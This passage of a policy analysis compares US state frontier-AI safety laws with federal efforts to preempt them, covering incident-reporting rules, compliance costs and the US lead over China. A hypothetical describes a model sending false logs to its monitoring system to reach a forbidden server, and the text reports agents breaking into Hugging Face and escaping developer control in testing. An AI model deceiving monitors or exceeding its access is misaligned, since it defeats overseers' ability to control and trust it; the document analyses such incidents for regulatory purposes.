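This would be a bigger change than the Illinois audits, because someone other than the developer would assess the danger and publish the findings. The main weakness is that early evaluators would work without an official standard for who is competent. The amendment gives the attorney general a year to develop standards for evaluators, but for companies that already qualify, the evaluations would start on January 1, 2027.

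Massachusetts's proposal to require independent AI evaluations may not become law. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, writes that the House version of the bill has no rules for frontier AI, and that a committee from both chambers has been negotiating since July 30. The talks were still deadlocked on December 3, and any bill not passed by the end of the session on January 5 will expire. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes Anthropic as at odds with other large firms over the proposal. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has warned of confusion.

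### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado often comes up in the same arguments, but its law, Senate Bill 24-205, dealt with software used in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing, not with catastrophes. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024. It could cover a landlord using a simple scoring program but might not cover a company training the world's most powerful model.

The law required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A business using such a system generally had to run a risk-management program, assess the system's effects every year, tell people it was using AI, and let them appeal an unfavorable decision.

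The administration objected mainly to the part on discrimination. The law covered unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment, so a company could face enforcement over a system that nobody had designed to disadvantage anyone. Order 14365 warned that this might force AI models to produce false results to avoid such differences. The worry has some basis, because a nervous lender might make an accurate model of loan defaults less accurate if it rejected more applicants from one group. But the law required reasonable care, not equal outcomes, and federal employment law has long covered unintentional discrimination too. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcement against unintentional discrimination, so the administration disagrees partly with existing law and not just with new AI rules.

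Businesses complained as well. Colorado moved the law's start date from February to June 30, 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Elon Musk's xAI challenged the law in court, and on April 27 a federal judge temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that the 2024 law never took effect because Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 14.

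Colorado's new law covers technology that processes personal data to produce outputs such as predictions, rankings and scores, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). It applies when those outputs "materially influence" an important decision. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes a shift from broad governance duties to notice, recordkeeping and human review. A rejected job applicant could still learn about the software and ask for a person to review the decision, but the employer would no longer have the old law's broad duty to manage the risk of discrimination in advance. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

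Colorado's 2024 law, which the state repealed within two years, was one of the administration's best examples of state overreach, but it was never good evidence against SB 53.

### What a developer would have to report

Suppose a large developer's staff in San Francisco, New York and Chicago use an unreleased model to write code. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, engineers find that the model has been sending false logs to the company's monitoring system, which let it reach a server it wasn't supposed to use. Nobody had set up a test to provoke this, and nobody is hurt.

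The company first has to decide whether this is a "critical safety incident". All three laws use the same four categories:

- someone gets at or steals a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

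The false logs fit the description of deception. The company's lawyers might argue that they don't show a materially higher catastrophic risk, but suppose that the company accepts that they do. It then has these deadlines:

| Government | Who must hear about it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New York | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4 |
| Illinois | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4 |
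| California | Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday, March 16 |
| Federal government | Nobody, under any general AI statute | None |

In New York and Illinois, the reporting period starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so the developer can't wait for a full investigation. The states ask for nearly the same information: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. The company would probably write one report by Thursday and send it to all four offices.

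If the engineers also learned that the model had tampered with hospital equipment and that patients were in imminent danger, all three states would require the company to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, or by 9 a.m. on Tuesday.

The White House task force's October 2026 demand for immediate disclosure has no legal force. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires publicly traded companies to disclose cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors, but it wouldn't obviously cover a model that misbehaved inside the company and did no financial damage.

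The state definitions of a reportable incident leave out many AI failures. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But the agents injured nobody and the damage was far below $1 billion, so OpenAI would have had to report the incident only if it fell into the category for deception. OpenAI could have argued that the agents were attacking another company, not deceiving their developer, and that they were taking a hacking test at the time. SB 53 may therefore not have required a report of the year's best-known AI accident, even though the law was written with such dangers in mind. Most of the 80 or more occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing would not have been reportable either, unless someone was hurt or the agents had deceived the company in a seriously dangerous way.

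The biggest weakness of the state laws is that their reporting rules catch few near misses, which are the least harmful way to learn of a coming disaster. The White House's October demand is much broader because it isn't limited to particular kinds of incident.

### The first year of SB 53

Major AI developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53, as the California Legislature noted in the bill. The law made those frameworks harder to drop. A company that wants to weaken its framework because a competitor is catching up now has to publish the change and justify it.

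Anthropic published a separate compliance document in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and the risk that a model sabotages its developer or escapes control. These topics closely follow the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows how hard it can be to enforce a plan that a company wrote itself, since the company can benefit from its own vague wording. The Midas Project couldn't sue under SB 53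 because only the attorney general can seek the law's penalties.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack relies on two older general laws. New York and Illinois have had nothing to enforce yet. Outsiders also can't easily judge how well California's reporting system works, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The state's first annual anonymized summary of the reports is due at the beginning of 2027.

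### The points of conflict with federal policy

Illinois will require something quite similar to what leading developers promised Trump in the September accord. The states and the White House disagree over whether such promises should have legal force, whether the public should see the results, and who gets to enforce them, rather than over the content of the laws.

The clearest conflict is over duties that apply before any harm occurs. Blanche and Bessent both rely mainly on penalties after something has gone wrong. Under SB 53, a large developer can owe a penalty for ignoring its own safety plan even if nothing bad happens. The law is meant to work this way, because a company that skips a safety check without causing harm may cause harm the next time. The administration opposes this kind of burden on harmless conduct.

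The state laws impose a lighter burden than the phrase "FDA for AI" suggests, because no state official has to approve a model. If the objection is to governments coming between a developer and its customers, the federal export ban on Anthropic's models did more of that than California's SB 53 has.

Order 14365 also objects to state laws that force AI companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment, which limits a government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. The objection is weaker for plain facts, such as a model's release date, and for confidential incident reports, which resemble what many industries already send their regulators. It is stronger when a company must publicly assess whether its model could help cause a catastrophe, because such an assessment is closer to an opinion on a contested subject.

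The Massachusetts proposal would be the most vulnerable to federal objections because its risk reports would have to include enough evidence and reasoning for a reasonable person to reach a conclusion similar to the developer's. The states can reply that the company still chooses its own conclusion, and that they punish only materially false or misleading statements, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

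The last conflict is over who should set the rules for AI. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for about 40 percent of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A developer can't easily avoid all three, and building a separate model for the rest of the country would make little sense. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect created a national standard.

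The state laws are so similar that the complaint about a patchwork is weaker, at least for frontier safety. But their similarity also supports a different federal complaint, that someone in Texas has no vote for the legislators in Sacramento, Albany and Springfield who wrote the shared standard, or for the attorneys general who will interpret it. The three attorneys general could read vague phrases like "materially increased catastrophic risk" differently, and New York's power to add requirements makes the problem worse. Identical definitions should still keep down the cost to developers of complying with several versions.

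### Where a federal standard could take over

The administration and the states agree on some things. In May 2025, Trump signed the Take It Down Act, a federal law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Order 14365 calls for a federal law that would override many state AI laws, but not those on child safety. SB 53 and similar laws in other states deal with other dangers, so this agreement doesn't protect them.

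The state safety laws also defer to the federal government. They exclude risks from its lawful activities, and California's does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. More importantly, each law has a clause that lets a federal standard substitute for the state's own rules.

California and New York can each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting if it is at least roughly as strict as the state's requirements. A developer can then choose to follow that federal standard instead. It wouldn't have to send California a separate report, but it would still have to send New York a copy of its federal one. If it then failed to meet the federal standard, it would be breaking state law.

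The inclusion of guidance documents is surprising, because federal guidance usually isn't binding. It means a state attorney general could enforce a voluntary federal standard against any developer that had chosen to rely on it. It also means the administration could replace much of the states' reporting system without waiting for Congress, but it would have to publish a standard with a clear definition of an incident and a firm deadline, which the October statement lacks, and persuade the states to accept it.

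Illinois would let a federal standard replace more of its law, but on stricter terms. The standard could replace the whole act, including the safety plan and the audits, as long as it required independent audits at least roughly as strict. A voluntary scheme is unlikely to qualify, but a federal statute might. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the core of the state laws is already inspiring a possible federal bill. The FRONTIER Act, as Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced it, would make the largest developers publish safety frameworks and submit to independent audits, according to *What They're Saying*, from Trahan's office. If Congress passed a bill like that with incident reporting as strict as Illinois's, Illinois could let developers follow it instead of the state's own law, even if Congress never overrode state laws.

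## Do state laws slow AI development?

The administration's case against state AI laws depends on two factual claims. The first is that complying with what officials call a patchwork of different state laws takes up a lot of AI companies' time and money. The second is that the United States will lose its lead over China if rules slow its companies down. The patchwork is a real problem for start-ups that sell AI products in many states, but there is hardly any evidence that the state safety laws have slowed the largest developers. The United States leads China by only about three months, according to one measurement from December 2026, and nobody has shown that regulation has much effect on the size of that lead.

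### Counting the laws

State lawmakers introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144, up from 634 introduced and 99 enacted in 2024, according to *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, an article by MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation. S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026) gives MultiState's count of bills enacted in 2025 as 145, while Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts 159, plus another 109 enacted by July 1, 2026. Lawmakers in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups.

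The number of bills says little about the burden on companies because most bills fail. New York and several other states also often use two matching bills to make one law. Even the number of laws is misleading, since trackers include study committees, school programs, self-driving cars and "right to compute" laws, which are meant to protect the industry from regulation. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) sorted the first 136 laws of that year by what they require:

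| Main effect of the law | Number of laws |
|---|---|
| Restricts deepfakes | 65 |
| Puts duties only on government agencies | 19 |
| Requires nothing of anyone, for example by setting up a study group | 26 |
| Puts duties on private companies that use AI | 16 |
| Puts duties on private AI developers, sometimes along with users | 10 |

Six of the ten developer laws deal with companion chatbots or AI that poses as a health professional. Only one, California's SB 53, is about the safety of frontier models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) used a similarly narrow definition and found that, of 210 bills that could affect private AI development or use, 20 had passed.

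New York and Illinois have since enacted their own safety laws, and Connecticut adopted whistleblower protections for frontier developers' employees but not the other duties. By Brennen's count, states enacted 268 AI laws between January 2025 and July 1, 2026. Less than 2 percent of them are aimed at frontier developers.

### What compliance costs

There appears to be no good public estimate of what SB 53 costs the companies it covers. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis deals with the state's own expenses, such as the cost of enforcing the whistleblower rules.

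The closest official figure comes from the Biden administration's draft rule on reporting by frontier developers. The Commerce Department expected the rule to take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year and to cover no more than 15 of them. At 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, as Rinehart (2025) calculates in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* If the rule covered only five, it would be 1,000 hours each. Three industry associations told the department that its estimate was much too low.

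Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also tried a new method, asking three language models to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours. For the Biden rule, their answers ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours in the first year. He then had leading models read New York's RAISE Act. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart 2025) reports estimates of 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year.

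These estimates are guesses, and Rinehart himself calls the earlier ones "heroic". They aren't based on any company's records, and similar answers from several models prove little because the models learned from much of the same text. The New York estimates are for the original bill of June 2025, which was much stricter than the final law.

Even the highest estimate, 2,810 hours of work, comes to $1.4 million at $500 an hour, which is less than 0.3 percent of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large". The estimate leaves out burdens that a developer may mind more, such as greater legal risk or having to reveal useful information to competitors. But it also includes work that the leading companies were already doing voluntarily, which isn't a cost of the law.

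Colorado's first law produced much bigger numbers. Common Sense Institute (2025), a think tank that favors free enterprise, estimated that the law could cost the state 30,359 jobs and $5.5 billion in output in 2030. It started from a study of the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, which found that investors made fewer venture capital deals in Europe afterward and put less money into each. It fed these results into a model of Colorado's economy in three steps:

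1. If growth in this kind of investment fell by 17 percent, Colorado would have 328 fewer jobs in 2030.
2. If it fell by 39.6 percent, the loss would be 764 jobs.
3. If the technology sector's whole contribution to economic growth fell by about 40 percent, the loss would be 30,359 jobs.

Nearly all of the headline figure comes from the third step. The European study doesn't support that step, because a drop in the average size of venture deals is very different from an equal drop in the growth of an entire sector. The institute separately calculated that six industries that use AI would lose about 40,000 jobs if the law raised their production costs by 1 percent, a figure it chose as an illustration. It also mostly left out any benefit to consumers.

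Official estimates for California's privacy rules are a better guide to laws like Colorado's. Economists working for the state expected its rules on automated decisions to require 240 to 360 hours of programming per business, costing about $22,000 to $33,000 in the first year. That would be a trivial expense for a large bank but could be a significant one for a small lender. Because the rules could apply to tens of thousands of businesses, the economists put the first-year total at $835 million. Broad rules on the use of AI can therefore cost an economy far more than a safety law that covers a handful of developers.

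### Start-ups and the largest developers

New York's RAISE Act reserves its most onerous requirements for large developers, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A start-up that builds an app on somebody else's model normally has no duties under the act. *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, an American Innovators Network campaign page, warned that the act would "crush small startups", but that is wrong about the final law.

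Start-ups have a much stronger complaint about the laws on particular products. For example, a small company with a mental health chatbot would face different rules under the state laws that MultiState describes. Utah lets the company operate but forbids it to sell users' personal information or show them undisclosed advertising. Illinois allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy and forbids them to let AI talk to clients therapeutically. Nevada forbids AI to practice mental health care. If the chatbot also counts as a companion, California requires it to remind children every three hours to take a break. The company would have to build different versions of its product and stay out of some states.

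Engine therefore has a point when it says the central problem is inconsistency rather than any single rule, though nobody seems to have measured the total cost to start-ups. It is also getting harder to blame one party for the inconsistency. Brennen finds that states enacted 14 chatbot laws in the first half of 2026, eight of them in states where Republicans control the government. Many of these laws protect children, and Order 14365 exempts child safety from the preemption the administration seeks from Congress. The administration's plan could leave in place much of the patchwork that start-ups face while removing laws that don't apply to them.

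Large companies can comply with differing laws more cheaply. Bryan McGowan of the consulting firm KPMG told S&P Global that most of them build one set of AI controls around international standards instead of tailoring it to each state. KPMG sells this kind of advice, but the approach makes sense, especially for the safety laws, which share most of their text. Law firms still see a burden. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the firm Wiley, calls the New York law another unique state standard. Its main example is New York's deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's. However, a company that meets New York's deadline also meets California's.

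### Investment, relocation and releases

No good study has measured SB 53's effect on investment or on the speed of AI development, and such a study would be difficult. The law has been in force for only 11 months, and it covers the leading American developers all at once, so researchers have no similar group of companies to compare them with. The New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect.

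The GDPR research is the best evidence that digital regulation can reduce investment. Besides the fall in venture deals, the Common Sense Institute cites a study that found the number of new mobile apps dropped by half shortly after the law took effect. Legislators writing broad rules should take these results seriously, but the results are weak evidence about SB 53 because the GDPR applies to almost any organization that handles Europeans' personal data, including very small ones.

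The main claim about relocation also concerns Colorado. Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), an opinion piece that the state's chamber of commerce republished, cites a report from the chamber's foundation. The report found that passing the 2024 law helped start a "tech-exodus". This could be true, since companies sometimes change their plans before a law takes effect. But leaving would have done little to avoid the law, because it covered anyone doing business in Colorado, wherever they had their offices. The RAISE Act likewise applies to developers that deploy a frontier model in New York.

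Model releases also do not appear to have slowed. Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and two stronger versions by early December. It might have moved faster without SB 53, but no developer appears to have publicly blamed the law for delaying or withholding a model. The best-documented interruption came from the federal government, when the Commerce Department's export letter kept Fable 5 off the market for 18 days.

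For frontier developers, then, the claim of a costly patchwork rests on predictions rather than observed effects.

### The American lead over China

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days earlier a public proprietary model first reached the score of a given open-weight model, one that anybody can download. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads by about three months among downloadable models.

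Others have found longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI compared the best Chinese and American models from 2023 onward and, separately, open-weight and closed models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) tested one leading Chinese model for the US government. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looked only at hacking ability.

| Source | Model that is behind | Period | Gap |
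|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best Chinese open-weight model | December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models from any country | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, from China's Z.ai, on hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models | Average, 2023–2025 | 7 months (range 4–14) |

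The table's rows compare different things, so they don't show that the lead shrank after SB 53 took effect. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so some of the shorter gaps probably understate how far behind the Chinese models are. Raschka also leaves out proprietary Chinese models, which might narrow the gap, and unreleased American models, which might widen it.

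The gap can be larger for particular skills. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent in a British and American test of hacking ability, while top US models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Moonshot has since replaced Kimi K3. A model that is behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each.

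### Why the United States is ahead

Most explanations of the American lead over China start with chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was this ban, not money. Capital also matters. Stanford University's AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, although these figures leave out much of the Chinese government's spending. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), a Chinese commentary, adds that American companies learn from many users doing real work with their products.

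The United States has a less clear advantage in talent. The think tank MacroPolo found that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, though many of them worked in the United States. American immigration policy may therefore affect competition with China more than a California reporting rule does.

No study appears to separate the effect of regulation from these other causes. The effect on the American lead is also hard to estimate because Chinese developers partly learn from American ones. CyberScoop notes that the US government has accused them of widespread distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If the accusation is right, slowing the leading American developers would also slow some of their Chinese competitors, so the lead would shrink by less than the American delay.

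### China's own rules

China regulates its AI companies, in some ways more strictly than any US state does, though David Sacks has argued that China would not be subject to restrictions like those proposed for American companies. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. One company's employee told the Financial Times in 2024 that this process had taken months. The service must also uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard says a model should refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it is supposed to refuse. Companies have also had to label AI-generated content since September 2025.

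This is closer to an "FDA for AI" than anything in SB 53, yet Chinese developers have still stayed within months of the frontier. But the Chinese rules are mainly about political control, and they exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so they may not slow research much. Sacks is closer to the truth on the catastrophic risks that SB 53 addresses. By the start of 2026, China had no comparable binding law, only voluntary commitments from DeepSeek and other leading developers.

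The state laws also may not cover any Chinese models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10^24 operations and that Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max with about 1.5 × 10^25. Both figures are well below the states' threshold of 10^26, so SB 53 would not count either system as a frontier model. Chinese developers may have passed the threshold since.

### Could a safety rule cost the lead?

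A lead of 93 days is short enough that a long delay would matter. If a rule delayed every new American model by one week, and companies kept working on their next models in the meantime, the delays wouldn't add up. The lead would fall once, from 93 days to 86. The longest review in the administration's own voluntary scheme is 30 days, which would use up almost a third of the lead if it postponed public release by that long. An approval process with no deadline could use up all of it.

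SB 53 has no waiting period. A developer has to publish its risk summary by the day of release, and its staff can write the summary while engineers finish the model. In principle, a company might hold back a model for fear of what it would have to disclose, but that would sometimes be the right decision.

Accidents can also delay development. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits, Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, and GM gave up on robotaxis the following year. California's permit system hadn't prevented the accident, and Cruise's competitor Waymo kept growing afterward. But a serious accident with a frontier model could affect more than one company, because customers and legislators may not distinguish between developers that use very similar methods.

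Some people in the industry go further and argue that good controls pay for themselves. Anthony Habayeb, who runs the AI governance company Monitaur, told S&P Global that early research links spending on such controls to higher revenue and margins. But his company sells them, and the link may exist because successful companies have more money to spend on governance. The better argument is that a start-up with customers in 12 states would save money if one rule replaced 12, even if that rule were fairly strict.

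The size of the lead therefore gives the administration a good argument against licensing or any other rule that could delay a release for months, but a poor one against laws that require developers to publish a plan and report serious incidents.

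## How is the administration trying to stop state AI laws?

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025, directs the federal government to use lawsuits, grant money and agency rules against state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so every part of the plan depends on a court striking a law down, an agency adopting a competing rule, Congress acting, or a state backing down. The administration met the order's first deadline and missed the next three. The most important missed deadline was for a Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws, which was due on March 11, 2026 and still hadn't appeared in late June. That delay held up other parts of the plan. Meanwhile, states have kept passing AI laws.

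### Trump's complaints about state laws

The Federal Register (2025) prints the order in full. It opens with three complaints:

- Fifty different sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups.
- Some states make companies "embed ideological bias" in their models. Trump's only example is Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination.
- Some states regulate beyond their own borders and so interfere with interstate commerce.

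These complaints apply to different laws. Start-ups struggle mainly with rules for particular products, such as chatbots. The complaint about bias is about discrimination laws. The complaint about regulating beyond state borders applies most to California's SB 53, because a developer can't easily build one model for California and another for Texas.

Trump promises in the introduction to his executive order to act against "the most onerous and excessive laws", but his instruction to the Justice Department covers any state AI law that is inconsistent with a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Congress hasn't passed such a framework, so officials have to decide for themselves which laws are inconsistent with it.

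| Section | What the order requires | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The attorney general sets up a group to sue over state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | The attorney general created it on January 9 |
| 4 | Commerce publishes a list of onerous state laws | March 11, 2026 | Commerce had not published it by June 22 |
| 5 | Commerce issues a notice denying some broadband money to the listed states | March 11, 2026 | Commerce had not issued it by June 22 |
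| 6 | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a national disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce's list | The 90 days had not started by June 22 |
| 7 | The FTC explains when federal law overrides state laws on "truthful outputs" | March 11, 2026 | The FTC proposed a statement on July 1, and it was still a proposal on August 31 |
| 8 | White House advisers recommend a federal law | None | The White House published a recommendation in March 2026 |

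### Two task forces at the Justice Department

The Justice Department memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) created a group whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. Its members come from the Civil Division, the Office of the Solicitor General and the offices of the department's senior leaders. They consult White House advisers about which laws to challenge.

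The order suggests arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it. It also allows any other ground the attorney general considers valid, and the Justice Department relied on one in its first case. In April 2026, the department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado and argued that the state's law violated the Equal Protection Clause, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026).

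A commentary from the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, counts this case as the task force's first win (WLF, 2026). That is a generous reading, because the court didn't decide whether the law was valid. It paused enforcement because Colorado was likely to replace the law anyway, as Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) explains. The WLF commentary also acknowledges that lawsuits are a slow way to remove state laws, because each lawsuit challenges only one.

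In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, which appears to be separate from the AI Litigation Task Force, whose only purpose is to challenge state laws. The new task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (Bonk, 2026) quotes its aim of preventing AI from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad". The department could still assign the same lawyers to both task forces.

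The new group is also the Justice Department's main link to a third body, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which demanded incident reports from AI companies in October.

### The Commerce Department's missing list

The order gave Commerce 90 days to evaluate state AI laws and identify the onerous ones. At a minimum, Commerce has to name laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. Commerce could try to put SB 53 in the second group, since it is mostly about disclosure. The order also lets Commerce identify state laws that promote innovation.

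Commerce's evaluation of state AI laws was due on March 11, 2026. Six weeks later, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that it was overdue, and on June 22 the WLF commentary said Commerce had yet to publish it. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* (2026) wrongly states that Commerce published the evaluation on March 11 and named SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Colorado's law and a California law on training data. The wiki also dates the FTC's policy statement to March 11, though the FTC didn't propose one until July. That statement was also due on March 11, so the wiki's dates seem to be based on an assumption that the agencies met their deadlines.

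The delay matters because other parts of the order depend on the list. In early 2026, S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026) expected the evaluation to guide the Justice Department's lawsuits. The department can sue without it, and did so in Colorado. But Commerce can't deny a state broadband money for being on the list until the list exists.

A White House official told Axios in April that there would be more progress in the coming weeks and months. The Commerce Department didn't respond to Axios's questions. One likely reason for the delay is that the agencies had little time to write new policies that would hold up in court. An unpublished list may also be useful as a threat, because a state can't easily challenge a label it hasn't received, but the threat becomes less convincing each time a deadline passes and nothing happens.

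### Broadband money and other grants

The order's main financial threat involves the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program, or BEAD. Senator Maria Cantwell, in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, puts the program at $42.45 billion. In 2025 the administration rewrote the program's rules to favor cheaper ways of connecting homes, and said the change saved about $21 billion.

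Trump wants to use part of these savings to pressure states. Under the order, a state with a listed law could still get money to build networks but would lose its "non-deployment funds", which are for other purposes, such as computers for poor households or Wi-Fi in apartment buildings. Commerce must apply the penalty "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", but how much the law allows is disputed.

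Federal broadband (BEAD) funding gives the administration only modest leverage over the states it most wants to influence. California's BEAD allocation was about $1.9 billion, to be spent over several years, while the state's annual budget is more than $300 billion. Small rural states have more to lose, but the states with safety laws are California, New York and Illinois.

The order's provision on other grants could matter more. Every federal agency has to review its discretionary grants and decide whether it may attach conditions about state AI laws. To qualify under such conditions, a state would have to refrain from passing an offending law or, if it already had one, sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the money. A five-year grant could therefore suspend enforcement of a state law for five years without a court striking it down or the legislature repealing it.

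Agencies don't need Commerce's list to do this, because the conditions can cover any AI law that conflicts with the order's policy. But the order sets no deadline and only directs agencies to determine whether they may impose such conditions, so an agency could conclude that it may not.

### A national disclosure standard

The FCC regulates radio, television, telephone and similar services. Section 6 of the order requires the FCC's chairman to begin a proceeding on "a Federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would preempt conflicting state laws. This is the section that most directly concerns SB 53 and its equivalents in New York and Illinois.

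The FCC proceeding is also one of the slowest parts of the administration's effort. If Commerce had met its own deadline, the FCC would have had to start by June 9, 2026. It would first ask whether to adopt a standard at all. It would still have to write one and show that Congress had given it power over AI models.

California and New York can already accept a federal incident-reporting standard that is about as strict as their own, so the FCC could fairly easily remove the differences between their rules by keeping most of the substance. But the order favors minimal burdens, which suggests a weaker standard. If the standard were much weaker, the administration would have to win a fight over whether it preempts the state rules.

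### The "truthful outputs" theory

The FTC issued its proposal almost four months late. The commission voted 2–0 to seek public comment until July 31 (FTC, 2026). At the end of August, the federal government's official record still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal.

The theory behind it, which Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes in detail, has five steps:

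1. AI companies tell customers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to achieve the user's goal as accurately as possible.
2. Customers therefore reasonably expect truthful answers and honest predictions, apart from mistakes that the technology can't yet avoid.
3. A company that secretly steers its system toward a different goal misleads its customers, which section 5 of the FTC Act forbids.
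4. A company can't excuse this deception by pointing to a state law.
5. If a state law requires the deception, it conflicts with the FTC Act, and federal law preempts it.

Suppose a developer sells Colorado employers a tool that ranks job applicants, and the tool ranks men above women. Colorado's 2024 law covered unintentional discrimination too, so the developer might have adjusted the rankings to comply. An employer that didn't know about the adjustment would think the rankings were the tool's best prediction of who would do the job well. Under the FTC's theory, the developer has deceived the employer, and Colorado's law pushed the developer to do so.

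Colorado's 2026 replacement for its AI law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The new law makes clear that existing state discrimination law applies to AI tools, and it doesn't hold a developer liable if a customer uses a tool in a way the developer didn't intend. The FTC says the new law still "poses many of the same concerns" because fear of liability pressures developers to change what their tools produce.

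The FTC is right that a company deceives customers if it advertises a tool as accurate and secretly skews the results. But its claim that Colorado requires this deception is weak. The developer could comply with both laws by telling employers plainly that it adjusts the rankings to reduce differences between men and women. The FTC accepts that truthful disclosure can prevent deception, though it wants the disclosure to be prominent enough to change what customers expect.

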